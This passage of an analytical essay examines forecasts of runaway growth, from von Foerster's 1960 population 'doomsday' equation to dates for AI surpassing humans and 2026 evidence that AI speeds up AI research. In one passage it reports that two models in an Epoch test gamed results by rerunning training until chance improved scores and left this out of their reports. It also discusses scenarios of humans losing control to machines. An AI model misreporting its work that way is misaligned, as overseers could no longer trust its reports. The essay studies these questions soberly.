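Demographers disliked the paper from the start. Two years after it appeared, the public health expert Harold Dorn wrote that the forecast would set a record for how quickly events proved it unreliable, according to a *Science* report that Slashdot reproduces in *A 1960 Paper Published In Science Predicts World Will End Next Month* (2026). Yet the formula's predictions stayed close to the actual population for three decades. The mathematician Brad Willms notes in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that in 1994, halfway to the predicted doomsday, the population was slightly larger than the formula predicted.

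Someone watching the growth rate could have seen by about 1980 that the loop had stopped working, before this was clear from the total population. In the formula, the annual growth rate is 0.99 divided by the number of years remaining, which comes to 1.5% in 1960, 2.1% in 1980, 2.7% in 1990 and 14% in 2020. The actual rate peaked at a little over 2% in the 1960s and was already below 2% by 1980. The total was still close to the formula's in 1990 only because the population had grown faster in the 1960s than the formula required.

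### The date and its margin of error

The calculation gave 2026.87, plus or minus 5.5 years, so doomsday could have fallen anywhere from spring 2021 to spring 2032. The .87 corresponds to mid-November, but the margin is too wide for the decimals to be meaningful. November 13 was also von Foerster's birthday. *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* quotes the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen, who says the exact date "was a joke" (Gibbs, 2026).

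Von Foerster and colleagues made other jokes. They calculated that Charlemagne could have used the formula and the population estimates of his time to predict doomsday to within 300 years, and Napoleon to within 30. They also ran the curve backwards and found that the world's population was a single "Adam" about 200 billion years ago, far longer than any estimate of the age of the universe. They wrote that our great-great-grandchildren would not starve but would be "squeezed to death".

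In the formula, the population always doubles in about half the time left before it becomes infinite (the paper's figure of 0.445 appears to be a slip, because its general equation gives 0.503). It would therefore double about every five years by 2016 and about every six months by the end of 2025, as the data journalist Amanda Shendruk (2026) notes in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*. Demographers pointed out that a population can't double in less than the nine months of a pregnancy, a limit that the formula passes in 2025. If the curve had continued, the population would not have reached one person per square metre of land until about eleven hours before it became infinite.

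### Why the population loop broke

The loop depended on people turning better technology into more surviving children. For a while they did, because medicine and sanitation cut death rates while birth rates stayed high. Then parents around the world began having fewer children, and the average fell from 5.3 per woman in 1963 to 2.2 in 2023, according to the World Bank. Under the formula, a population of 8 billion would grow by about 4.3% a year, but the actual rate is now below 1%.

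Cohen told Gibbs that von Foerster hadn't allowed for people choosing to have fewer children. That is true of the equation but not of the whole paper. Von Foerster and colleagues argued that humanity should control its own numbers with a "peoplo-stat", modelled on a thermostat, and should cut the average family to just over two children. Their suggestions included legislation and heavy taxes on larger families. They expected this to be extraordinarily difficult. Fertility has since fallen almost to the level they recommended, in many countries without any such law or tax.

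Their forecast also stated only what would happen if population kept growing as it had for two thousand years. It gave no reason to think that such growth would continue. Smaller families therefore made the date irrelevant without exposing any error in the arithmetic.

### What people said in 2026

As the date approached, the press mostly treated it as a curiosity. The historian Alan MacEachern (2026, *Dr. Doom and the Housewife*) recalled the sensation the paper had caused in newspapers around the world. DeGeurin (2026, *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026*) pointed out that the population was only about 8.3 billion and that demographers in dozens of countries now worry about too few births.

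In October, *Science* published "Demographic 'doomsday' misses the mark", a reflection by the economist Javier Birchenall. Slashdot quotes his conclusion that the equation's failure is "a cautionary tale about the dangers of extrapolating from historically exceptional circumstances". Population grew rapidly in the decades before 1960 because death rates were falling and birth rates had yet to follow, which left an unusual gap between them.

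In *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, Luis Rocha (2026) replied that Birchenall had missed the humour of von Foerster's paper. Rocha, who had discussed the equation with von Foerster, says von Foerster wanted to show how hopeless it is to predict a self-regulating system from a fixed model, and to persuade people to act before scarce resources forced them to. The call for a peoplo-stat supports this reading. But von Foerster's paper also expresses "considerable confidence" that technology will keep up with population for at least three more generations, and says doomsday can be predicted to within about ten years. Von Foerster took the acceleration seriously, even though he was joking about the day and perhaps about the infinity.

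### From more people to more ideas

The economist Michael Kremer gave the loop a firmer foundation in his 1993 article "Population Growth and Technological Change". He assumed that every person is equally likely to come up with an invention and that everyone can use an invention once it exists. A population twice as large will then improve its technology twice as fast. He also assumed that for most of history people used better technology to feed more children, so that living standards hardly rose. If population keeps pace with technology, then

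growth rate of population = growth rate of technology = g × N

where N is again the population and g is a constant. The number of people added each year is the growth rate times the population, or gN². The solution is

N = 1 / (g × (T − t))

where T is the date at which the formula gives infinity. This is the doomsday equation with the power of 0.99 rounded up to 1. On von Foerster's figures, every additional billion people raises the annual growth rate by about half a percentage point.

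Kremer also found a natural experiment. When the last ice age ended, rising seas cut off the Americas, Australia and Tasmania from the connected lands of Europe, Asia and Africa. If large populations invent faster, the largest region should have advanced fastest. By about 1500, Europe, Asia and Africa together had the most advanced technology and the densest population, followed by the Americas and then Australia, while the Tasmanians had one of the simplest sets of tools known. On Flinders Island, a small island near Tasmania, people had died out. This order fits Kremer's theory, but there are only a few cases, and the regions also differed in climate and in the plants and animals that people could domesticate.

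Kremer's model does not have to run to infinity. He allowed for parents who have fewer children once they are rich enough, which breaks the loop between population and growth at about the point where it actually broke. But children speed up growth only because some of them grow up to have ideas, so anything else that had ideas would repair the loop.

### Researchers without births

In *1960: The Year the Singularity Was Cancelled* (Alexander, 2019), the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander argued that the world had been heading for a singularity until population growth slowed. The Industrial Revolution had partly compensated by adding machinery, but economies could no longer turn wealth into researchers at an accelerating rate. AI might let them do so again, because money buys computers, and computers running AI could do research.

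On this view, the new loop begins when a larger economy pays for more AI programs that do research. These programs improve technology, and better technology makes the economy larger. The slow and unreliable step in the old loop was turning wealth into people. A human researcher takes about 25 years to raise and train, and parents may prefer one child and a bigger house to a larger family. Someone with a capable AI program can copy it in minutes if there is a computer to run it on, and smaller families don't slow this down.

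Alexander labelled the essay "very speculative" and credited most of its good ideas to the AI researcher Paul Christiano, according to the opening reproduced by SSC Podcast (2019). Four days after the doomsday date, the computer scientist Ben Recht (2026) wrote in *The Doom Franchise* that today's predictions of an AI apocalypse resemble the overpopulation models of the 1970s, which used charts and simulations to give an illusion of objectivity. Recht's comparison is a good reason to distrust forecasts that simply extend a curve. It is less damaging to Alexander's argument, which starts from the failure of the population forecast and names the step that failed. Its defenders have to show that AI can replace that step.

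In 2020, the economist David Roodman modeled this acceleration using estimates of gross world product, the total output of the world economy, from 10,000 BC to 2019. He added random shocks to a growth equation so that simulated economies could spend long periods ahead of the trend or behind it. When he ran the model forward, output became infinite at different dates in different runs, with a median of 2047. Roodman, who did not believe that output would become infinite, took the result as a sign that growth of this kind is unstable. He also showed that the same kind of model can end in collapse if the economy uses up natural resources.

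The date of 2047 contains no information about AI. It comes from the historical tendency of larger economies to grow faster, and AI is only a proposed reason why that tendency might return. How far growth has already fallen behind is easy to calculate. Roodman estimated that the growth rate rises with output to the power of about 0.55, so each doubling of the economy raises its growth rate by about 46%. Without the random shocks, the time remaining until infinity is then

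1 / (0.55 × present growth rate)

Starting from its growth rate of roughly 3% in 2019, the world economy would take about 61 years to reach infinity, which gives a date of 2080. To reach infinity in 2047, it would already have had to be growing by about 6.5% a year in 2019 and by nearly 9% in 2026. World growth since the pandemic has been around 3%. Random shocks could explain some of the shortfall, but growth rates stopped rising in the second half of the twentieth century, which Roodman had not expected from his model. If AI restarts the loop, it will first have to make up this shortfall.

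### Whether the past really accelerated smoothly

In "Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?" (2020), Ben Garfinkel, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, objected that curves fitted to 12,000 years of history rely on figures that, for most of that time, are little better than guesses. Nobody counted the world's population in 5000 BC, and scholars often filled gaps by assuming a plausible growth rate. A curve fitted to these figures therefore partly reflects those assumptions.

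The close fit that von Foerster and colleagues reported for the doomsday equation depended on the particular population estimates they had found. For the year 1, the formula gives 95 million people, while the estimates that the US Census Bureau has collected range from 170 million to 400 million. For the year 1000, the formula gives 187 million, and the estimates range from 254 million to 345 million. The population therefore roughly doubles over those thousand years according to the formula, but the lowest estimates rise by only about half and the highest fall.

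Garfinkel accepted that growth is far faster today than it was in the ancient world. But he thought that most of the increase came with the Industrial Revolution, and that the evidence for steady acceleration before then was weak. If so, history contains one great jump in growth, or two counting the invention of farming, rather than a smooth curve that could be extended to predict a date. We could not tell from that pattern whether the next jump, if there is one, would come in 2040 or in 2400.

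In "Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes" (2000), the economist Robin Hanson found that two million years of estimated world output fit a series of exponential stages, each with its own doubling time. The model therefore has no mathematical singularity, but it can still give an idea of how fast output would grow in another stage.

| Stage | Doubling time of the economy | Speed compared with the previous stage |
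|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | |
| Farming | 909 years | 246 times as fast |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 144 times as fast |
| Next stage, if the pattern holds | 9 to 16 days | 144 to 246 times as fast |

The economy grew by a factor of a few hundred in each earlier stage, and Hanson thought that this "weakly suggests" a new stage within the next century. His caution was right, since the pattern consists of only two transitions. The industrial doubling time of 6.3 years also comes from his fitted curve, and the world economy has never come close to doubling that fast. If industry's doubling time were 20 years, the next stage would double the economy every 30 to 51 days. A stage that followed the same pattern need not involve machines replacing people, so the argument for displacement needs a separate reason to think that AI is what could grow so quickly.

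Garfinkel's objection also applies to Hanson's hunting stage, which has the least evidence. But arguments that growth rose in steps weaken Alexander's case less than they weaken Roodman's date. If AI could replace researchers, growth might speed up whether or not it had followed a smooth curve since the Stone Age.

### Signs that growth would give in advance

William Nordhaus, who won the 2018 Nobel prize in economics, proposed looking for a singularity in recent economic statistics. In "Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?", circulated in 2015 and published in a journal in 2021, he asked how easily computers can replace other inputs. Computing power gets cheaper every year. If businesses can use it in place of workers, land and ordinary equipment, they will spend a growing share of their money on it, and overall growth will come to depend on the fastest-improving part of the economy.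 If computing power only works alongside other inputs, its share of spending will fall as it gets cheaper, and growth will depend on whatever remains scarce.

Nordhaus argued that in the first case, productivity growth should speed up, investment should rise relative to output, capital goods should get cheaper at an accelerating rate, and wages should eventually grow faster. None of this was happening in the United States. Capital was taking a growing share of income, and information technology was becoming a larger part of capital, as the first case would also predict. But when he extended those two trends, they took about a century to reach the level that a singularity would require.

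His data came from before the spread of large language models, so his verdict that a singularity was not near does not settle whether one is near in 2026. The list of signs is still useful because they can be checked before 2047. A rising capital share by itself is weak evidence, since many other things can raise it. Accelerating productivity across the whole economy would be much stronger evidence, because every date of this kind depends on that acceleration.

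AI's success in one sector could also be a misleading sign of growth in the whole economy. In Nordhaus's framework, cheap computing can transform software and entertainment while the supply of houses, power lines and hospital care still limits overall growth. This bottleneck, which also appears in Restrepo's model, would prevent a singularity.

### Limits on ideas and resources

Inventing often gets harder as technology advances, but Kremer's loop assumes that it does not. Nicholas Bloom and three other economists reported in "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" (2020) that keeping up the regular doubling of transistors on a chip took more than eighteen times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. Since 1960, economies have supplied many more researchers despite smaller families, by sending more people to university and into laboratories, yet growth in rich countries has not accelerated.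 Adding researchers would therefore restart the loop only if AI could add them faster than ideas get harder to find.

Trammell and Korinek's estimate for the whole economy makes the condition precise. The 26% improvement from doubling research effort is one-third of a doubling, and each further round of AI research adds one-third as much as the round before:

1/3 + 1/9 + 1/27 + … = 1/2

The rounds add up to half a doubling, or a 41% improvement, and then the process fades out. Research alone could sustain the acceleration only if each doubling of effort yielded at least a full doubling of technology. AI that can only do research might therefore bring a burst of progress without a singularity.

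If machines can also build and run the factories, as in Trammell and Korinek's case of full automation, any continuing improvement makes growth accelerate. This assumes more than Alexander does, because it requires robots that can do construction, mining and repair as well as AI that can do science. It is also the version in which a shortage of human births would stop mattering.

Physical limits would end the acceleration before any quantity became infinite. If energy use grew in step with the economy at the pace of Hanson's next stage, it would match all the sunlight reaching the Earth's surface within four to seven months, after growing roughly 5,000-fold, or just over twelve doublings. The economy would then have to become far more efficient, find energy elsewhere or slow down.

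A limit that high does little to protect workers, because the economy could grow a hundredfold and still use only about 2% of that energy. Machines might have taken over most paid work long before then.

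## Dates for machines surpassing human intelligence

A growth curve can give a date even if nobody has asked what machines will be able to do by then. Most forecasters of displacement start from the machines instead. They estimate when computers will be as intelligent as people, then reason about what such computers would do next. Their argument has three steps:

1. Parity: machines reach human-level intellectual ability.
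2. Self-improvement: these machines design better ones, which design better ones still, until machines far surpass people.
3. Loss of control: humans are then no longer the ones who decide.

Some writers date parity and others date what comes after it, so two forecasts can name very different years without contradicting each other.

### Turing's heresy and Good's explosion

In about 1951, Alan Turing, who had worked out the theory of the general-purpose computer in the 1930s, argued that machines would match human intelligence and that humans would lose control of them. He did so in "Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory", a talk on *The '51 Society*, a BBC radio programme from Manchester. A panel discussed each guest's talk, and its regular members included the philosopher Michael Polanyi and the mathematician Max Newman, according to an introduction to Turing's talk, *Intelligent Machinery,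 A Heretical Theory (c.1951)*.

Turing proposed a machine that would start simple and learn from experience under a teacher, and contended that it could come to imitate a human mind very closely. He expected intellectuals to fear for their jobs, but thought they would probably be wrong, because they would have plenty to do trying to understand what the machines were saying. Once the method worked, he thought, "it would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers". The machines would not die, and they could sharpen their wits by talking to one another. He therefore expected them to take control at some stage, as in Butler's *Erewhon*.

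Turing argued that machines would keep what they had learned, whereas much of what human experts know is lost when they die, and their students have to start again. His argument doesn't involve machines designing other machines. It gives a good reason to expect machines to overtake us eventually, but it doesn't explain why greater ability would put them in charge. On that point Turing only referred his listeners to Butler.

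Turing gave no date in the talk. In "Computing Machinery and Intelligence" (1950), he had predicted that in about fifty years a computer could fool an average questioner at least 30% of the time in a five-minute typed conversation. On the radio in January 1952, Newman raised the case of a contest with no questions barred, and Turing said it would be at least a hundred years before a machine stood a chance in one.

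I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing on breaking German codes, added self-improvement to the argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design even better ones, and an intelligence explosion would follow. History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity* credits him with the concept because of this argument.

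Good's argument depends heavily on defining the machine as better than everyone at everything. Such a machine must also be better at designing machines, but one that merely equals people might not set off an explosion. Good also compares the machine with any one person, while a modern chip takes thousands of engineers to design. A machine could outdo each of them and still be slower than all of them together, unless its owners could afford to run thousands of copies. The argument leaves open how much better each new machine would be and how long it would take to design.

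Good wrote that the ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. He was hopeful at the time, and began the paper by saying that human survival depended on building such a machine early. James Barrat reports in *Our Final Invention* (2013) that by 1998 Good suspected "survival" should read "extinction", because international competition would make it impossible to stop the machines from taking over.

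SuperintelligenceRecord's *I. J. Good* quotes Good as saying it was "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century. He did not calculate this date. He also thought the machine's designers would first have to understand more about the brain or about thought, but nobody could predict when that would happen.

### Moravec's calculation from the retina

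Moravec, who welcomed machines as humanity's descendants, tried to replace this kind of judgement with measurement in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998). The retina is a part of the brain that biologists understand unusually well, and engineers had written programs that do a similar job. His method was to take the amount of computing those programs needed and scale it up to the whole brain.

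The retina detects edges and movement at about a million points, ten times a second. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes

1,000,000 × 100 × 10 = 1 billion instructions a second

The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching the brain takes

1 billion × 100,000 = 100 trillion instructions a second

Moravec estimates that matching the human brain would take 100 million MIPS (millions of instructions per second). He assumes efficient programs that reproduce the combined function of groups of about a thousand neurons. Simulating every neuron would take much more computing power.

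Moravec's estimate assumes that a cubic centimetre of brain does as much useful computing as a cubic centimetre of retina. By his figures, the retina has 100 million neurons and the brain 100 billion, a ratio of only 1,000, so scaling by neuron count would make the brain a hundred times less powerful than he concluded. He preferred volume because brain neurons tend to be much larger than retinal ones.

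Moravec used the chess computer Deep Blue to check his estimate of the brain's computing power. Deep Blue's special chips did the work of a 3-million-MIPS computer, about 1/30 of his figure for the brain, and in 1997 it played about as well as the world champion, Garry Kasparov. This fits the estimate if Kasparov could apply 1/30 of his brainpower to chess. Moravec found that fraction plausible but had no separate measurement of it. An estimate ten times higher would have fit equally well if the fraction were 1/300.

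His date also depended on price. He thought nobody would use a $20 million supercomputer to do what any human can do, so humanlike machines would make economic sense only when their "brains" cost about $1,000. Supercomputers of the time did a few million MIPS and cost tens of millions of dollars. At $30 million for 3 million MIPS, $1,000 bought 100 MIPS. For $1,000 to buy the 100 million MIPS needed, computing had to become a million times cheaper, which takes about 20 doublings of computing power per dollar.

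| Time for computing per dollar to double | Year in which $1,000 buys 100 million MIPS |
|---|---|
| 12 months | 2018 |
| 18 months | 2028 |
| 24 months | 2038 |

Moravec believed that computing power had doubled every two years after World War II, every 18 months in the 1980s, and every 12 months in the late 1990s. He concluded that suitable computers would appear in the 2020s.

A large error in the brain estimate would change this date little. The range that Restrepo cites, 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ operations a second, is 100 to 10,000 times Moravec's figure, but at 18 months per doubling it adds only 10 to 20 years. Moravec's earlier forecasts, which he recalled in *Robot Predictions Evolution* (Moravec, 2004), show that the assumption about money mattered more.

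| When he made the estimate | Operations a second to match the brain | Machine he had in mind | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 1 trillion | A million linked microprocessors, built by a project on the scale of Apollo | About 1984 |
| End of the 1970s | Not restated | A supercomputer, with as much effort as the weapons laboratories made | About 2000 |
| Mid-1980s | 10 trillion | A $10,000 computer | 2020 or 2030 |
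| 1990s | 100 trillion | A $1,000 computer | The 2020s, or about 2030 |

The date moved by more than forty years, partly because his estimate of the brain's computing power rose a hundredfold. The first two dates also assumed that a government would pay billions of dollars, and none did. By 2004 several supercomputers could do more than 10 trillion operations a second, enough to match his mid-1980s estimate of the brain, though robot researchers couldn't use them.

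His hardware forecast was fairly accurate, but humanlike robots did not arrive along with the hardware. Nvidia's RTX 5080, a graphics card that went on sale for $999 in January 2025, performs about 56 trillion arithmetic operations a second. That is within a factor of two of his target, although arithmetic operations aren't quite the same as instructions.

### Vinge's window and Kurzweil's two dates

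Vinge's 1993 forecast also rested largely on the hardware trend. His "within thirty years" meant by 2023, and he allowed for error with a window of 2005 to 2030. He mentions a 1992 workshop where most participants accepted Moravec's estimate that hardware would match the brain in ten to forty years, or between 2002 and 2032, a range slightly wider than Vinge's.

Some people at the workshop thought that single neurons might do far more computing than Moravec supposed, which could leave 1992 computers ten billion times too weak to match the brain. Vinge took this seriously and wrote that, if it was true, hardware progress would level off in the early 2000s because nobody could automate the design work needed to continue it. He also suggested routes to superhuman intelligence that did not depend on a machine matching the brain by itself, such as closer links between people and computers.

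The inventor Ray Kurzweil, in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), predicted human-level AI in 2029 and the singularity in 2045. He estimated that matching a brain takes 10¹⁶ operations a second and expected $1,000 to buy that much computing power by about 2020. He allowed the rest of the decade for software, which he thought researchers would develop partly by studying the brain in detail. In 2002 he had bet the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor that a computer would pass a demanding version of Turing's test by 2029.

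Ray Kurzweil arrived at 2045 by projecting how much computing power the world would buy each year. He calculated that in the mid-2040s $1,000 would buy 10²⁶ operations a second, and that the world would spend about $1 trillion a year on computing. One year's new computers would then perform 10³⁵ operations a second, a billion times the 10²⁶ he estimated for ten billion human brains.

Kurzweil puts the singularity in about 2045, when he expects new computers to be a billion times as powerful as all human brains. The factor of a billion does not follow from his curve of computing growth. By his figures, computing becomes ten times cheaper every two and a half years, so a billionfold increase takes 22.5 years. If he had chosen the year in which new computers equalled all human brains, the same curve would have put the singularity in about 2022.

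Kurzweil kept both dates in *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), whereas OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has said that the singularity has already begun. Kurzweil expects people to add artificial intelligence to their brains and merge with the machines, so neither of his dates marks a loss of control. His view is closer to Butler's theory of machines as limbs than to Turing's view.

### Hardware without software

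A computer as powerful as a brain still needs the right program to be intelligent. Moravec's own adviser, the AI pioneer John McCarthy, thought in the 1970s that existing computers were already fast enough. He joked that the field lacked the theoretical breakthroughs of two Newtons and three Einsteins.

Moravec replied in *Ripples and Puddles* that this could seem plausible for reasoning but was "preposterous for sensing", because eyes and ears take in megabytes of raw data every second. He expected the software to come from programs that learned from examples, which were replacing hand-written ones as computers got faster. Factories would use machines perhaps 1,000 times as powerful as a robot's own computer to learn from large data sets, and then copy the results into every robot. AI companies now train and distribute their models in roughly this way.

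Learning needs far more computing than Moravec's hardware target suggests. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, reports in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that training most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Moravec's $1,000 computer would need about 32,000 years to perform 10²⁶ operations. By his estimate of the brain's speed, a human brain performs about 6 × 10²² operations in its first twenty years, so 10²⁶ is about 1,600 times as many.

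Kaplan also writes that algorithmic progress has been the main source of recent gains in what models can do. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, 2025) combines many tests into one scale of ability and uses it to estimate that algorithms become about six times as efficient each year. At that rate, the same ability would need about 1/7,800 as much computing after five years. A date based on hardware prices alone ignores this progress. It could be too early if the software isn't ready, or too late if better software needs less hardware than the brain does.

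Moravec was right that AI improves at the pace at which its researchers get faster machines. Kaplan calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Researchers find better algorithms largely by running experiments, so cheaper computing also speeds up progress in software. The hardware trend is reasonable evidence that machines were getting closer to human intelligence, but it can't be used to predict the year they would match it.

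### Thorstad and Modis on sustained acceleration

Even if machines matched human intelligence, Good's explosion would require their improvement to keep accelerating. The philosopher David Thorstad, in "Against the Singularity Hypothesis" (2024), doubts that it would for long. Ideas get harder to find, as Bloom and colleagues showed for computer chips. Greater intelligence can't much speed up some parts of research, such as running experiments, and the slowest essential part limits overall progress. Chips are approaching physical limits. Even where computing power grows exponentially, performance often improves only linearly, like the 50 rating points a year that Jones gives for chess computers. Thorstad adds that anyone who predicts such an unusual kind of growth needs strong evidence, and he finds little in the work of Good or his successors.

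In a simple model, the pace of AI progress depends heavily on how hard new ideas are to find. Suppose the first generation of AI takes a year to design its successor, and each generation does research twice as fast as the one before. Suppose also that each doubling of speed takes more work than the last.

| Work needed for each doubling, compared with the one before | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|
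| 1.5 times as much | 3.8 years |
| Twice as much | 10 years |
| 3 times as much | 113 years |

In the top row, all the later doublings together would take less than three more months, which is the explosion Good had in mind. In the bottom row, every machine still designs a better one, as Good said, but progress slows almost to a stop.

Defenders of the explosion can answer this point with the estimates Trammell and Korinek cite for AI software, which correspond to the top row. In the chess example, steady gains of 50 points a year took computers past every human player without any acceleration. A burst that stopped after ten doublings would still leave machines doing research 1,000 times as fast as when it began. Even if Thorstad is right that acceleration must end, people could lose control before it does.

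Theodore Modis, a physicist who works on forecasting, argues in "The Singularity Myth" (2006) and later essays that nothing in nature grows exponentially forever. He argues that growth that looks exponential is the lower part of an S-curve, which steepens until its midpoint and then levels off. Kurzweil had used Modis's data on the milestones of cosmic and human history as evidence of acceleration. Modis fitted an S-curve to such milestones and concluded that change was fastest around the end of the twentieth century, so milestones would get further apart from then on.

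On the usual S-curve, the growth rate is

r × (1 − N/K)

where N is the present level, K is the ceiling and r is the growth rate at the start. At 1% of the ceiling, growth is still 99% as fast as it was at the start. At 10% it is 90% as fast, and only at the midpoint has it fallen to half. Someone low on the curve therefore can't tell from the data how high the ceiling is.

Kurzweil answers that each technology follows its own S-curve, but a new one takes over when the old one slows down. The history of chips mostly supports him. Moravec recalls that experienced engineers warned in the mid-1970s that miniaturisation was nearly over, and that newspapers and magazines repeated the warning in 1996. The slowdown in ordinary microprocessors that Thompson and colleagues describe eventually came, but by then graphics chips had taken over most AI work. But this history doesn't guarantee that a new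 technology will take over next time.

Modis is surely right that a ceiling exists. But it would keep machines from displacing people only if it lay near human ability, and a curve fitted to milestones such as the invention of farming can't show where it lies. So far AI shows no sign of having passed the midpoint of its growth curve, after which progress would slow. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on its index of AI ability grew almost twice as fast over two years as it had over the two years before. The faster growth began in April 2024, around when companies started training models to reason step by step. A new training method can therefore speed up progress before AI systems do much of the research, so acceleration doesn't always mean that machines are improving themselves.

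### AI at work on AI

AI systems now help build their successors. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that each engineer was producing eight times as many lines of code a day by the second quarter of 2026, although the company says this is "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol carried out the later stages of training another model, Luna, from a fairly vague request, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model*. But Luna is smaller and cheaper than Sol, and an intelligence explosion requires machines to build machines more capable than themselves. OpenAI judged in its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) that neither model reached the company's "High" threshold for AI self-improvement.

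The best evidence that self-improvement has begun comes from Anthropic, which gave the evaluation group METR access to internal data and staff for eleven weeks. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that the company is improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports a central estimate of 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, though other reasonable ways of analysing the data give results from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from every developer, the figure fell to 1.4. METR guesses that AI is responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

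Outsiders can't check most of the case for this, because Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR observed no bottlenecks of the kind Thorstad describes that would prevent further acceleration, but Anthropic redacted that analysis too.

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), Ajeya Cotra of METR writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. She first estimates how much AI must already be helping. Progress comes from more computing power and better algorithms, so if AI speeds up only algorithmic progress, algorithms must improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast for overall progress to double. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and computing for experiments. If the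 two matter equally, multiplying the rate of algorithmic progress by some factor requires multiplying labour by the square of that factor. Allowing for uncertainty about the speed-up, Cotra estimates a four- to ninefold increase in labour, which she raises to perhaps tenfold because ideas have been getting harder to find. Anthropic's staff informally put the boost at about twelvefold.

Under the same assumptions, doubling the pace of progress again would be much harder. If algorithms supplied half of the earlier progress, they must improve at three times their original rate to double the overall pace, and at seven times that rate to double it again. Squaring these gives 9 times the original labour for the first doubling and 49 times for the second, even if ideas get no harder to find. AI might well provide that labour, since companies can run many more copies of a better model. But each further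 acceleration takes more labour while computing for experiments remains scarce, which is Thorstad's point about bottlenecks. One year of faster progress can't show whether the added AI labour will outweigh these constraints.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes how Epoch AI tested whether models could make a research discovery without human help. Epoch gave 3,000 hours of graphics-chip time each to GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, asked them to invent a training technique, and compared the results with a recent human method that neither model had seen. Sol's technique achieved 35% of the human method's gain by a generous count, but it also slowed training. Adjusting for the slowdown, Epoch put the figure at 15%, and even this seems to have come from copying older methods. Fable 5 made no real improvement.

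Both models presented failure as success. They repeated almost identical training runs until chance produced a better score, and Fable 5 acknowledged that its repeats had no other purpose. Yet its report on the results barely mentioned them, and Sol's left them out. The training data for two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, probably covered the human method, but neither model could match it. The difficulty therefore lay in implementing ideas as well as coming up with them.

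Epoch set a demanding standard by comparing the models' work with a successful human paper. Most human attempts at a new training method probably fail too, so the test doesn't show how the models compare with a typical researcher. It also covered only one problem. But Good's argument depends on machines that can do the whole job, and these models could not.

The results from METR and Epoch are compatible. An assistant that writes code and runs experiments can make a researcher several times faster and still be unable to do research alone, because the researcher chooses the question and notices when a result is due to chance. METR's evidence supports faster progress with people involved, but only something like a pass on Epoch's test would show that progress could continue without them.

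### What machines could do by December 2026

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed that had been unproven since 1859. He found it with Claude, as Understanding AI reported in "An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem" (2026). The proof ran to 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The next day, after several independent checks, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it in "Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis" (2026). Michael Rubinstein's "Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis" (2026) reports further computer checks that confirmed it. Alpöge guided the approach at first, but by his own account, quoted in Mowshowitz's "Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis"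 (2026), Claude far outpaced him near the end.

Results were less dramatic for office work. Epoch tested models on tasks its staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and marked them by the standards it applies to people. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored 65% on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). When an Epoch researcher had earlier tried to automate his own job, the AI failed every task.

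These results bear mainly on whether machines have reached parity with humans. In mathematics, a machine has now helped to do what no human had managed alone, so at least part of the work was beyond human level. But Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that surpasses everyone at every intellectual activity, and a machine that earns two-thirds of the marks for an office job doesn't qualify. Whether it counts as human-level depends on the definition, as it did with AGI. A forecaster could say that parity arrived within Vinge's window if it requires only some superhuman achievements, but not if it requires competence across a whole job.

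The proof is limited evidence for self-improvement, because a machine working in Lean can try an argument, find out for certain whether it is valid, and try again. AI research has no such checker. Two identical training runs can give different scores, so someone has to judge whether an improvement is real, and the models in Epoch's experiment judged this badly. Skill at mathematics may help machines design better algorithms, but they would also need to judge messy results reliably.

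None of these achievements shows that humans have stopped making decisions. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* of 30 November 2026 says that people in AI companies still set research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue. The Decoder reports that Anthropic says humans make only a single-digit percentage of the directional decisions in its research. Both could be true. If a laboratory makes 1,000 such decisions a year and people make 50 of them, those 50 might include which model to build and whether to release it, or they might be trivial. The percentage also doesn't show whether people could take back the decisions they have delegated.

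A machine can be far better than people at mathematics, or even at designing machines, and still do only what they ask. Loss of control therefore needs a separate argument, which neither Turing nor Good really gave. Good's proviso about docility concerns what the machine will do when its goals conflict with what its makers want, and tests of ability can't settle that.

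## Claims that the turning point has already passed

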